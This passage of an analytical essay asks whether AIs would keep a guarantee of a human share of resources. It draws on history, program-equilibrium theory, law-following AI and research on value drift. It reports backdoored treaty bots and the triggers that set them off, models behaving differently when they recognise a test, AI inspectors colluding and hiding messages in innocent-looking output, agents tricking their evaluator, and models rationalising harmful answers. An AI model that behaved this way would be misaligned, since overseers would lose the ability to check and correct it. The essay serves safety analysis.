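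Independent India then needed the princes to give up their states peacefully, so it promised them annual payments, called privy purses, which the constitution of 1950 guaranteed free of tax. By 1970 the payments cost about 50 million rupees a year, roughly a thousandth of the central government's spending. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi tried to abolish them anyway, arguing that such a privilege had no place in an equal society. Her first constitutional amendment narrowly failed in the upper house, and the Supreme Court struck down a presidential order to the same effect. She then won a large majority in the 1971 election, and by the end of the year Parliament had amended the constitution to end the payments.

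This is the closest case to the small-share proposal. A weaker party gave up its territory for a tiny payment that the stronger one could easily afford. The weaker party had a constitutional guarantee and a court willing to enforce it, but it lost the payment after 21 years. The payment's small size did not protect it because opponents objected to the privilege itself. An AI that objected to idle owners could take even a tiny holding for the same reason.

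The abolition also gives Assadi some support, since other owners became less secure when Parliament weakened the constitutional right to compensation for property the state took that same year. But the same majority wanted both changes, so the abolition may not have caused the weaker protection, and India's economy did not collapse.

### Tasmania

Assadi's most plausible example of total expropriation that left the expropriators better off is British Tasmania. He says that the islanders had lost almost all their technology during some 10,000 years of isolation, that they had no authorities to negotiate with, and that the survivors of a brief war died out in exile.

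Historians such as Henry Reynolds, Lyndall Ryan and Nicholas Clements describe a different kind of conflict. The fighting was worst between the mid-1820s and the early 1830s, and killed more than 200 colonists and many hundreds of Aboriginal people. In 1830 the governor sent more than 2,000 men in a line across the settled districts to drive out the resisting bands, and they captured two people. Assadi's comparison of the Tasmanians with humans of half a million years ago is also misleading, because the Tasmanians were modern people with languages, art and detailed knowledge of their country.

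From 1830 George Augustus Robinson, a builder employed by Tasmania's governor as a go-between, travelled with Aboriginal guides and persuaded most of the remaining bands to stop fighting. Reynolds argues that they left their country on a promise that they could return. The government sent them to Flinders Island, where many died of disease. In 1846 a group of the exiles petitioned Queen Victoria, insisting that they were free people who had given up their country under an agreement. Descendants of Aboriginal Tasmanians still live in Tasmania, most of them from families that formed on the islands of Bass Strait.

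So Tasmania is better seen as a case in which nobody enforced the bargain than as one in which no bargain could be made. Assadi says that humans and AIs, unlike the islanders and the British, would begin inside one property system. But once the Tasmanians stopped fighting, they depended entirely on the colony's good faith, as humans would depend on the AIs' good faith in the standard case.

### Small states that lasted

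Some tiny states have survived for centuries among much stronger neighbours. San Marino, which covers about 60 square kilometres, declined Napoleon's offer of more land in 1797 and stayed out of Italian unification. Andorra has had two overlords since 1278, the Bishop of Urgell in Spain and a French lord whose rights later passed to France's head of state. Monaco made something close to a small-share bargain in 1861, when it gave up most of its territory to France in return for money and recognition of its independence. It has kept the rest for more than 160 years, though Italian and German troops occupied it during the Second World War.

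In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal counts a state as dead when it loses control of its foreign policy to another state. Of the 207 states that existed at some time between 1816 and 2000, 66 died, 50 of them violently. About half the countries on a map of 1816 have disappeared. If the risk had been constant, each country would have had a nearly 0.4% chance of disappearing each year and a 2% chance of lasting 1,000 years.

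Fazal found that violent state death almost stopped after 1945. She credits a norm against conquest that the United States did much to establish and enforce. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition expelled the Iraqi army within seven months. Other scholars give more weight to nuclear weapons, or to the lower value of land in modern economies. These causes are hard to separate because they appeared at about the same time. Kuwait also had oil that the coalition cared about, so both the norm and its own interests favored intervening.

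The norm against conquest protects a state's survival better than it protects all of its territory. Fazal found that after 1945 powerful states were more likely to replace a weak state's government than to annex the country. Dan Altman found in his data on conquest since 1945 that attempts to seize part of a country remained far more common than attempts to seize a whole one. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union in return for assurances about its borders from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia annexed Crimea 20 years later and launched a full invasion in 2022. Moscow controlled the launch codes, so Ukraine might have struggled to use the weapons, but it gave up whatever leverage they offered.

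Weak states cannot rely on rivalry between great powers to protect them. Fazal found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were more likely to die than other states. Each rival fears that the other will seize the buffer first, and neither can credibly promise not to, so both have a reason to seize it early. The great powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality in 1839. This did not stop Germany from invading in 1914, but Britain went to war partly to uphold the guarantee, and Belgium recovered its independence after four years of occupation.

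Low value explains San Marino's survival better than Kuwait's, while Andorra's two overlords each had a reason to keep the other from taking full control. Neither low value nor a balance between rivals is likely to last continuously for 1,000 years. A small holding can suddenly become valuable if someone finds gold or oil there, and rivals can settle their differences or go to war.

### How long written guarantees last

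Constitutions usually don't last long, although Hanson (2016), in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, lists them with rocks and buildings among the things that tend to. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied 935 constitutions written since 1789 for *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), and estimated a life expectancy of 19 years. If that is treated as a half-life, a constitution has a 3.6% risk of ending each year. Even a guarantee ten times as durable would have less than a 3% chance of lasting 1,000 years.

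Replacing a constitution doesn't necessarily end the rights in it, because a new one may repeat them. In India, the promise to the princes ended even though the constitution survived. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton also found that constitutions last longer when they are more detailed, written with the participation of more groups, and easier to amend. But easier amendment also makes it easier for the strong to remove a clause that protects the weak.

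Promises between states do no better. Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, found that states honoured their alliance commitments about half the time between 1816 and 2003. For non-aggression pacts, which are closest to a promise not to take a holding, the rate was 37%. These figures cover only promises tested by war. They leave out pacts that prevented a war, so 37% is not the chance that a pact will succeed.

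The promises described so far lasted for very different lengths of time:

| Promise | Made | Broken or ended | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Black Hills to the Lakota | 1868 | 1877 | 9 |
| Ukraine's borders | 1994 | 2014 | 20 |
| Payments to India's princes | 1950 | 1971 | 21 |
| The Kiowa, Comanche and Apache reservation | 1867 | 1900 | 33 |
| Cherokee land | 1791 | 1838 | 47 |
| Belgian neutrality | 1839 | 1914 | 75 |
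| The princes' territory under British rule | 1858 | 1947 | 89 |

Private endowments have sometimes done much better. In 1521 the banker Jakob Fugger founded the Fuggerei, a housing estate for poor Catholics in Augsburg. Residents still pay a yearly rent of one Rhenish guilder, now 88 cents, and say three prayers a day for the founder's family. The foundation has outlived the Holy Roman Empire, the Kingdom of Bavaria and the Nazi state, and it rebuilt the estate after bombing in 1944. It draws much of its income from forests, which kept their value through inflation.

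The Fuggerei was small and useful to the city, and no ruler had much reason to take it. England's monasteries were also old endowments, but they owned perhaps a quarter of the country's cultivated land, and Henry VIII needed money. He closed about 800 of them between 1536 and 1541, and Parliament passed laws that made the seizure legal.

### What carries over to AI

Many of these promises failed after the people who made them died or left power. Vallabhbhai Patel, the minister who had negotiated with India's princes, died in 1950, and a later generation of politicians felt no obligation to the princes. An AI that kept the same goals would not have this problem. But a new AI system with different goals would be like a new ruler, and developers might replace systems far more often than countries change rulers.

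The gaps in ability were also much smaller than the one humans would face with AIs. The Lakota could defeat an American cavalry regiment, and the Cherokee could hire a former attorney general to argue their case. Spirling's evidence that terms worsened as the gap in power grew is therefore discouraging for humans. But terms might not keep worsening indefinitely, because a stronger side that already has nearly everything may want the remainder less. The United States wanted land that settlers could farm at once, while the AIs in the standard case might have billions of galaxies to choose from.

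Another difference is whether the stronger side depended on the weaker one. British officials needed the princes' cooperation, and colonists profited from the fur trade. The Independent Institute, a free-market research organisation, notes that trade with Indians was much more common than violence in the first half of the nineteenth century, and that the United States had paid some $800 million for Indian land by the twentieth century. Humans who produced nothing would lack that protection and would be more like the Kiowa in 1900, whose land was worth more to others than their goodwill.

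Native Americans' late victories in American courts would also be hard for humans to repeat, because the judges were human and Native Americans were by then citizens who could vote, campaign and persuade their neighbours. AIs might come to regret a broken promise if their training had left them with some concern for humans, but the treaty record is no evidence either way.

Survivors are also easier to notice than groups that vanished. Far more people have heard of San Marino than of Cospaia, a tiny Italian republic that lasted from 1440 until its neighbours divided it in 1826. Historical records have the opposite bias, because lawsuits and wars document broken promises, while a neighbour who never takes a field leaves no record. Fazal's list is the more useful guide because it includes the states that died as well as those that lasted. But it covers less than two centuries, and every state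 on it had human neighbours.

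## Could AIs be bound to keep a guarantee?

Most of the protections described so far give the stronger side some reason not to take the holding but leave it free to do so. A guarantee would be much safer if the AIs could give up that freedom at the start, so that a later change in what they wanted made no difference. This would also solve the commitment problem, because the guarantee would no longer depend on the AIs having a reason to keep it.

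### Treaties that AIs would enforce

The philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote Forethought's essay on path-dependence, describes how two countries could bind themselves to a treaty indefinitely. Applied to humans and AIs, his method has four steps:

1. Both sides agree on a text that says what humans own.
2. They train an AI that understands the text and has enforcing it as its goal.
3. They build every police and military system so that it obeys the text, consults the treaty AI about unclear cases, and watches for attempts to build armed machines that don't obey.
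4. Each side checks that the other has done all this.

In the restraint condition, such a treaty would raise c, the cost of the force needed to take the holding. An AI that came to want the human galaxy would have to fight its own army to get it. MacAskill thinks such a treaty is possible in principle if interpretability researchers learn to read an AI's goals from its inner workings. He also thinks both sides would probably want some treaties like this, though not necessarily permanent ones, to avoid the waste of war.

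The treaty would change the kind of risk humans face. A plain promise can fail in any year, while a perfectly durable enforcer could fail only if its builders had made a mistake at the start. If the chance of such a mistake were 10% and there were no later risk, humans would have a 90% chance of keeping their share indefinitely. A plain promise with an annual risk of 0.1% would be safer only for about the first 105 years. However, assuming no later risk is generous, since the enforcer's goals might drift.

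The treaty also has to cover every armed machine. Suppose inspectors examine 500 of 10,000 military systems at random. They would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one disloyal system if there were 100, but only a 5% chance if there were one. One might be enough if it could secretly build others.

The two countries in MacAskill's example each have an army to put under the treaty. Humans in the standard case have no army to offer, so the AIs would be binding themselves and getting nothing in return. Humans would need to have the enforcer built earlier, while the AIs still wanted something from them.

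### Building the enforcer together

Assadi considers treaty bots, which the parties to an agreement would design together, the most intriguing idea for helping AIs coordinate. He fears that one party might hide a back door in such a bot, meaning a secret rule that changes its behavior when it receives a particular signal. For example, a treaty bot might defend human property for a century, then stop when a certain number appeared in a message.

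Further training might not remove such a rule. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for governing groups of AI agents, cites research in which standard safety training failed to remove deceptive behaviour from a model and left a false impression that it was safe.

The United States had a similar problem when it let Soviet workers build its new embassy in Moscow. In the 1980s American inspectors found listening devices embedded in the structure, and the United States eventually had its own workers replace the top floors. Those inspectors knew what a microphone looked like, but humans examining a treaty bot might not recognise a back door if they saw one.

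Assadi makes this point about weaker parties in general, who might not be able to design a treaty bot or inspect it properly. Humans could insist on a bot simple enough for them to understand. But a simple bot would be easier for more capable AIs to fool, and it might not recognize a new kind of attack on the holding.

### Programs that can read each other

An AI might instead prove its intentions by showing others its source code, the written instructions that a program follows. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, worked out what this could achieve in theory. In his model, each player submits a program that chooses an action for them, and each program can read the other's text before it acts.

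Take Salib and Goldstein's prisoner's dilemma, in which peace is worth 3,000 to each side, mutual attack 1,000, and a surprise attack 5,000 to the attacker. Suppose each side can submit one of two programs:

- **Matching program:** if the other program's text is the same as mine, don't attack; otherwise, attack.
- **Attacking program:** always attack.

The payoffs below list the humans' result first.

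| | AI submits the matching program | AI submits the attacking program |
|---|---|---|
| Humans submit the matching program | 3,000, 3,000 | 1,000, 1,000 |
| Humans submit the attacking program | 1,000, 1,000 | 1,000, 1,000 |

If humans submit the matching program, the AI gets 3,000 by submitting it too. If the AI submits any other program, the humans' program attacks and the AI gets at most 1,000. A surprise attack worth 5,000 is no longer possible, so neither side gains by switching programs. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium. The matching program is older, and *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces it to work from 1984.

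Tennenholtz also proved, more generally, that readable programs can sustain any possible outcome in which each player gets at least its "threat point", meaning what it could secure even if everyone else did their best to hold it down. This is discouraging for a party with no power at all.

In the earlier example of humans and an AI dividing two units of resources, peace failed because the AI would not hand over 0.15 in the second period. If the two sides fought over the second unit, the AI would win 0.95 on average and lose 0.1 by fighting, leaving 0.85. It would also have 0.85 after handing over the 0.15, so a human program that fought unless the AI did so could ensure that the AI gained nothing by refusing. Humans would lose by carrying out this threat, but the AI would have to believe it if their program left them no choice.

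If humans had no chance of winning and could do no damage, the AI's threat point would be the whole unit, so readable programs could not sustain any payment to humans. The two sides would have had to exchange programs in the first period, when a war would have left the AI with only 0.7 over both periods. Even that would work only if the AI could not replace its program later. Players in Tennenholtz's model can't do so because they submit their programs only once.

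### Why a neural network is hard to read

The matching program is fragile even when both sides are ordinary programs. According to *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), adding an irrelevant comment to one copy's code would make the other attack. Humans and AIs are very unlikely to run identical programs anyway.

Computer scientists have therefore designed programs that base their choice on what the other program will do, whatever its text. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes one called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a mathematical proof, up to a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Earlier researchers showed that if the length limit is large enough, two copies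 of DupocBot both find a proof and cooperate, even though the task seems circular because each has to prove that the other will find a proof about it.

This approach needs a program whose behaviour someone can prove from its code. Most of today's advanced AIs are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the network, but the file contains no line such as "respect human property", and nobody knows how to prove from the weights that the network will do so. Assadi compares neural networks to biological brains and doubts that sharing weights would give AIs a clear advantage over humans, whose brains doctors can already scan.

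Running the network is another option. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability, say 1%, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what the simulated opponent does. Two such programs simulate each other in a chain that ends after about 100 steps on average, when one cooperates and every earlier step copies it. Against an opponent that always attacks, this program would cooperate 1% of the time, so in the game above the attacker would expect 1,040, far less than the 3,000 it could get from peace.

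This method doesn't require the program's opponent to be easy to interpret, so it suits neural networks better. But humans would need enough computing power to simulate an AI far more capable than themselves, and the simulated AI would have to behave as the real one would, which it might not do if it realised it was in a simulation. Simulating one decision would also give humans little evidence about what the AI will do after several centuries of learning.

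The theory has had little practical testing. In 2022, *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* reported only one known published study that applied machine learning to program equilibrium. The programs in that study learned to cooperate when each took account of how its own behaviour affected the other's learning.

### AIs trained to obey the law

AI developers could also try to build AIs that obey the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents in high-stakes jobs, especially in government, should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. Such an agent would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out legal ones. The law would place duties directly on AI agents, as it now does on companies, and officials would test whether an agent obeys the law before using it in government.

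O'Keefe and colleagues say that current methods for training such agents often fail in leading models and offer no strong guarantee for more advanced ones.

Some critics doubt that AIs can understand the law well enough to follow it. *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025) tested whether AI models could follow the citation manual that American lawyers use. It argues that if models can't follow rules like these, they are unlikely to follow laws that are disputed and keep changing. But AIs' legal ability seems to be improving quickly. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that an OpenAI model earned several A+ grades on law school exams in 2025, while an earlier model earned no better than a B in 2022. The AIs in the standard case would probably know the law better than any judge, so the holding's safety would depend on what the law was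 and whether they wanted to obey it.

A law-following AI would also follow changes in the law. O'Keefe and colleagues say these agents must keep track of such changes. In 1901, such an AI would have helped open the Kiowa reservation to settlers, because Congress had approved it. In 1971, it would have stopped the payments to India's princes. Human officials are sometimes slow to carry out a law they think unjust, but law-following AIs might carry it out everywhere on the same day.

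Whoever interprets the law would have similar power. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that one judge could change how every law-following AI interprets a rule, and suggest that disputes over interpretation should first go to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country. They also ask whether agents in the executive branch should be able to refuse a president's interpretation of the law. They think an agent unsure what the law required might act on its prediction of how a court would rule, leaving out any chance to bribe or threaten the judge. That would protect a human owner only as long as the courts were fair to humans.

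One remedy is to let only humans make the rules. O'Keefe's earlier forum essay, *Law-Following AI 1*, defines law-following as obeying a defined set of "human-originating rules". If AIs obeyed only a human legislature, the legislature could protect humans' share without any force of its own, because no AI would enforce a law passed by other AIs. Humans would then be close to secure without the power to defend their share. The arrangement could still fail if AIs persuaded the legislators to give the share away, or if training did not make the AIs reliably obedient.

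Another remedy is to freeze the rule that protects the holding so that nobody can amend it, but a frozen rule would become outdated. According to *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), laws written for people may be inadequate for acts that are harmless when a person does them but damaging when an AI does them at superhuman speed or scale. An ordinary law against theft, for example, doesn't forbid building a shell around the Sun, although the shell would leave every landowner on Earth in the dark. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it naive to assume that the legal order will adapt itself to superintelligence. So humans would want a rule that someone could update to meet new dangers, but whoever could update it could also weaken it.

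### Checking a system more able than its inspectors

Treaty bots, readable programs and law-following AIs all require humans to judge what a more capable system will do. The most obvious way is to test it. By the earlier formula for security over time, a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years requires an annual risk of at most about one in 10,000. To be 95% confident of that from testing alone, humans would have to run the system through about 30,000 simulated years without a failure. For a 90% chance of lasting a million years, they would need about 30 million.

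Even that would prove little if the system could tell when humans were testing it. Pierucci and colleagues cite studies in which models behaved differently when they recognised a test, or appeared obedient under evaluation while pursuing different aims elsewhere. Most of these studies put models in artificial situations, so they show what models can do more clearly than how often they do it. But the problem should get harder as AIs get better at telling tests from real use.

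Inspectors can also read a model's reasoning. Many current models write out their thinking in ordinary words before they act, so a person or another program can check it for signs of bad intentions. This is one of the easiest forms of inspection, but a model might leave its real aims out of what it writes. The security of a treaty that relied on this method would be limited by the system whose reasoning was hardest to read.

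Monitoring a system after it is deployed is also hard. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that lawbreaking by deployed AI agents will often be difficult or expensive to detect, especially as agents get better at deception. A treaty inspector would have to monitor every police and military system at once.

Checking which program a machine is running is easier. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that chips could refuse to run any AI agent without a certificate, much as Apple controls which apps people can install on an iPhone. Such chips could help ensure that the treaty bot in use was the one humans had inspected. They would not show whether the inspection had missed something, and in the standard case AIs would be making the chips.

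### Rival AIs as inspectors

If humans can't check an AI, other AIs might do it for them. If ten AIs searched a treaty bot for back doors, and each independently had a 50% chance of finding a given one, all ten would miss it only about once in 1,000 times. But if there were a 10% chance that the inspectors were secretly working together to hide it, the chance of missing it would be at least 10%, however many inspectors humans added.

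Rival AIs would have their own reasons to inspect a treaty bot if it also guarded their borders against each other. Suppose two blocs of AIs each own 200 million galaxies and rely on the same treaty bot that protects the human galaxy. Each bloc would look for back doors that the other had planted, and humans would benefit from these inspections without spending their own resources on them.

The two blocs might still agree to remove the human clause and split the galaxy, gaining half a galaxy each. But removing the clause would not be worth it if reopening the treaty carried even a one in 400 million chance of a war that cost a bloc everything. So humans would be safer if their protection were part of the agreement that kept the peace between the blocs, and if the blocs could not easily amend one clause without reopening the rest.

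Humans might try to keep inspectors honest by rewarding any that reported a problem. Each inspector would then be tempted to report whether or not the others did, so those that had agreed to stay silent would face a prisoner's dilemma. But Tennenholtz's result applies to them too. If they could read each other's programs, each could choose to stay silent only if the others were sure to do the same, and the reward would no longer break their agreement.

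Duclaux and colleagues studied how much this depends on what AIs know about each other. In their model, a program may see its opponent's exact code, nothing at all, or something in between, such as its answers to questions. They used the prisoner's dilemma as a model of collusion and found that greater transparency increased both how much cooperation programs could sustain and how much emerged when more successful programs gradually replaced less successful ones. Real AIs are more complicated than these small programs, but the finding suggests a difficulty for any treaty between AIs. They would have to understand one another well to trust the treaty, and that understanding would also help them conspire against humans.

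Checking each inspector separately might not reveal such a conspiracy. Pierucci and colleagues argue that AIs that each behave well on their own can start to collude when they interact, and can hide messages in innocent-looking output such as prices. They propose outside institutions that would watch groups of agents as they work, record evidence and impose penalties.

Recent incidents involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, suggest that collusion between AI agents is a practical concern. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports that agents worked together to trick their evaluator and that some ended their own runs to get information for others. Agents built by rival developers might cooperate less readily.

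While humans still control AI development, they can choose inspectors from competing companies, have them examine a system separately, and limit what each can learn about the others. Once AIs run the laboratories, they would decide who inspects whom.

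## Would a guarantee survive centuries and new AI systems?

Suppose every AI meant to keep the guarantee when it took effect. Over the following centuries, the AIs would retrain their systems, copy them and replace them with better ones. Each step could cause value drift, a change over time in what an AI system or institution aims at. If the AIs replaced their systems every ten years, and each replacement had a 1% chance of losing the commitment to humans, the guarantee would have about a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years. For a 90% chance, the risk per replacement could be no higher than about 1 in 950.

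### Keeping a goal unchanged

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the most detailed case that drift is avoidable. It argues that once AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, people could build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

The goal first has to survive as information. A written text is limited because nobody can question it. The Bible, for example, contains no record of what its writers would have thought about technologies invented since. An institution could instead preserve an AI that understands the goal. Its founders would explain the goal to the AI at length, discuss awkward cases with it, and keep a copy for later generations to consult.

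Digital copies can correct one another. If each copy of a digit has a one in 1,000 chance of damage before the next check, the chance that most copies are wrong is about three in a million with three copies and about one in 100 million with five. This assumes that errors are independent. A meteor that hits a computer damages every copy in it at once, so the institution would also keep copies in many places, and eventually on other planets.

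Error correction protects a system against damage, but not against changes that come from learning. An AI that guards a galaxy has to keep learning about new machines and new dangers. Its goals might be stored separately, where learning doesn't change them. But human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and they change with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments. If AIs hold their goals in a similar way, experience could change them too. An AI could also keep the goal of protecting "human property" but come to understand something different by the phrase.

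Forethought suggests several ways to prevent this or catch it:

- When a new kind of question comes up, start a fresh copy of the original system, which has had no chance to drift, and tell it only what it needs to know.
- Start several such copies, give them the evidence and arguments in different orders, and let them discuss the answer.
- Reset the systems that do routine work to a tested state as often as possible. Where a job needs a long memory, have copies with less experience approve each important step.
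- Put important decisions to many systems with slightly different histories, and follow the majority.

If some argument still unsettled the systems, the institution could refuse to consider it and choose an option that was safe but not the best. In an extreme case, it could halt philosophy or even technology.

Majority voting works very well against random drift. If each of five independent systems had a 5% chance of having drifted, the chance that at least three had drifted would be about 0.12%. But voting would not correct a fault that all the systems share, such as a mistake in their original training, and even a 1% chance of such a fault would be a larger risk.

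| Systems voting | Chance the majority is wrong, independent drift only | Chance with a 1% shared fault as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.95% |
| 3 | 0.73% | 1.72% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 1.11% |
| 11 | 0.0006% | 1.00% |

The error never falls below about 1%, however many systems vote. Copies of one system are especially likely to share faults, since an argument that misleads one will probably mislead the rest. Systems of different designs would fail in different ways, but the more their designs differed, the harder it would be to make sure they all had the same goal.

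Replacing the original with something more capable is harder than copying it. Testers have to build situations that the new system can't tell from real ones. Forethought suggests moving in small steps, with many fast copies of the current system checking a successor that is only slightly more capable. Testers still couldn't create some situations. A disloyal successor might wait to act until someone showed it the factors of a particular huge number, which are very hard to find but easy to check. The institution could avoid this problem by never improving its AIs, but that would be safe only if nobody else improved theirs.

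### What the argument assumes

Forethought claims that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone is likely to build one. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman regard their arguments about storage and defence as solid. They are less sure about drift, because they can't show that they have identified every source of it. They are most confident that an institution could last for millions of years on Earth, which it could do by letting everything stagnate. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

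The argument also assumes that developers can give an AI the goal they intend. Solving an easier version of that problem would be enough, since AIs of about human ability could run the institution. The institution could also use very slow and expensive checks if it could stop anyone from using less reliable AIs. *AGI and Lock-in* does not discuss whether stable institutions would be possible after AIs with the wrong goals took over.

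Finally, the institution must begin with uncontested military and economic dominance to survive attempts to overthrow it. It could then run far more loyal AIs than it had opponents, enough to assign one to watch each human. Finnveden and his co-authors think that in practice it might only need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, and from leaving for parts of space it didn't control. The main exception is alien civilisations, which might already be stronger than the institution when they met it.

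Humans with a small share would not control an institution like this, and the techniques that preserve an AI's promise to humans would preserve its indifference to them just as well. Humans might keep their galaxy for as long as galaxies last if protecting it was one of the institution's founding goals, but they would have almost no chance of adding that goal later.

Dominance might also conflict with the terms humans would want. Humans in a remote galaxy could build weapons or a rival power unobserved, so a dominant institution would have reason to watch them closely or refuse to let them go at all.

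Humans could carry out part of the scheme without being the dominant power. They could store the guarantee in thousands of places, consult fresh copies of its original interpreter and put disputes to a vote. Everyone would then know exactly what the AIs had promised, but these steps would not stop an AI with an army from ignoring the verdict.

The AIs inside the institution might object to being reset and tested. Forethought acknowledges that doing this to minds that may be conscious raises severe ethical problems. AIs that objected would have a motive to end the arrangement, and ending it would also end any protection it gave humans.

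### What further training does to a model's values

AI companies already train language models in stages, and researchers have begun to measure whether values taught at one stage last through the next.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, put 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, to Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models at many points during training. The models settled on their positions early, while learning from example answers. The next stage, which rewards the kind of answer people prefer, rarely changed those positions much. But in standard datasets the preferred and rejected answers take nearly the same positions, and when the researchers built a dataset in which those positions differed, this stage did change the models' values.

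Training on an unrelated subject can weaken one of an AI's values. Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, started with a small Llama model trained on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. It scored 60.2% on 30 English questions about animal welfare. Its score fell to 35.7% after training on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness, but did not change significantly (65.2%) after the same amount of training on programming. Someone retraining an AI for a new job could therefore weaken its concern for humans by accident, and might not be able to predict which jobs would do so.

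A small amount of contrary training can do much more damage. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had a model choose ships for trading runs. It could follow a charter of rules or send the cheapest ship, and the ship that met the charter cost about one and a half times as much on average. The model first read 190 million tokens (word fragments) of documents about the charter, then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit pointed to the same ship. When the two later conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 164 of the examples (2%) replaced by ones that favoured profit, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

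In conversation, the version that had mostly abandoned the charter was hard to tell from the other. It could still describe the charter and endorsed it about as often. It also became more sensitive to price, following the charter less as the permitted ship became more expensive. An AI that had drifted like this might keep endorsing the guarantee to inspectors but break it when the human holding became valuable.

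*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) tested a stronger kind of pressure. The researchers trained gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, to follow a constitution with five rules, including one to avoid harm. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. After 60 steps, the model gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, against 82% for a version that had never learned the constitution. After 120 steps, the two were about equal. Continuing to reward the model for following the constitution on some of the other requests slowed the change but did not stop it.

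The constitution still affected how the model reasoned. Before 92% of its harmful answers, the model argued that its rules did not cover the request, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon", compared with 34% of those from the version without the constitution. Reminding the trained model of its rules did not restore its refusals. If AIs drifted in the same way, they might never renounce a promise to humans but keep finding reasons why it did not apply to a galaxy they wanted.

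Other results are more encouraging. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) trained Claude, Anthropic's AI model, on documents about its constitution. According to Khursheed and colleagues, the effects persisted through later training to avoid harm, and in other research the effects of training against scheming faded only slightly. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) found that a behaviour lasted better through later harmless training if the model had first been trained on documents explaining it, though the behaviour still faded and the result comes from a single run.

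Repeating old lessons may also help. In the simulations of *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), small networks learned rules of conduct from humans and then entered a setting that rewarded only finishing the task. Networks that learned only from their newest experience went from breaking the rules less than 1% of the time to 99.9% of the time. Networks that kept replaying all their past experience broke them at most 0.01% of the time. But replay also preserved early bad habits. When the task-only setting came first, the replaying networks still broke the rules about 10% of the time after ten times as much human teaching.

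These were mostly small models, and in the harshest tests the researchers deliberately trained against the original value, so the results don't give a rate of drift per century. They do show that a thoroughly learned value may not last if whoever controls the model's training wants a different one. Forethought's stored original avoids this problem because nobody retrains it. But the systems doing the daily work would still need retraining, and the original could correct them only if they kept deferring to it.

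### A pledge that its maker withdrew

The people or AIs who wrote a guarantee might also change it deliberately. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks from its models. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous ability. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

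Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for revising the policy. Tests had not shown clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, government action had been slow, and some safeguards for more capable models might be impossible without help from others. The company also argued that if it slowed down while its rivals didn't, less careful developers would take the lead. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

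Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the pledge always had an escape clause, which grew broader before the company dropped the pledge. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe. The second version extended this to any developer about to reach one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund conclude that openly dropping a promise was better than keeping one the company would not follow, and they note that its existing safeguards stayed in place. They also report that some people lost trust in the company's commitments.

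Anthropic always described the policy as a living document, so this was not like breaking a treaty. But its reason could easily apply to a promise made to humans. If several AIs each pledged to leave the human galaxy alone, and one came to suspect that a rival was about to use it as a base, that AI could see keeping its pledge as irresponsible, even if it had made the pledge sincerely.

Small revisions can also be frequent. Anthropic lists three further versions of the policy between April and May 2026. Humans would have to read every revision of a guarantee, and AIs could revise it far faster than companies revise their policies.

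A set of values may not cover every system either. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company wants Claude to have, applies to the company's general-purpose models, and some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. Similarly, a guarantee that bound the AIs governing a galaxy might not bind the simpler machines that mined it.

### Changes the text did not foresee

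Even if nobody amended the guarantee, the world could change so much that its wording no longer settled disputes about it. One likely dispute is over who counts as human. Scientists might learn to run scanned human brains as software, or people might replace more and more of their bodies with machines. A narrow definition could take the share away from people who had changed themselves, while a broad one could include AIs built from brain scans, which might copy themselves until the original humans were a tiny minority of the owners.

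Forethought lists three signs that a system has drifted instead of learning something new:

1. Its verdict plainly contradicts the stored goal.
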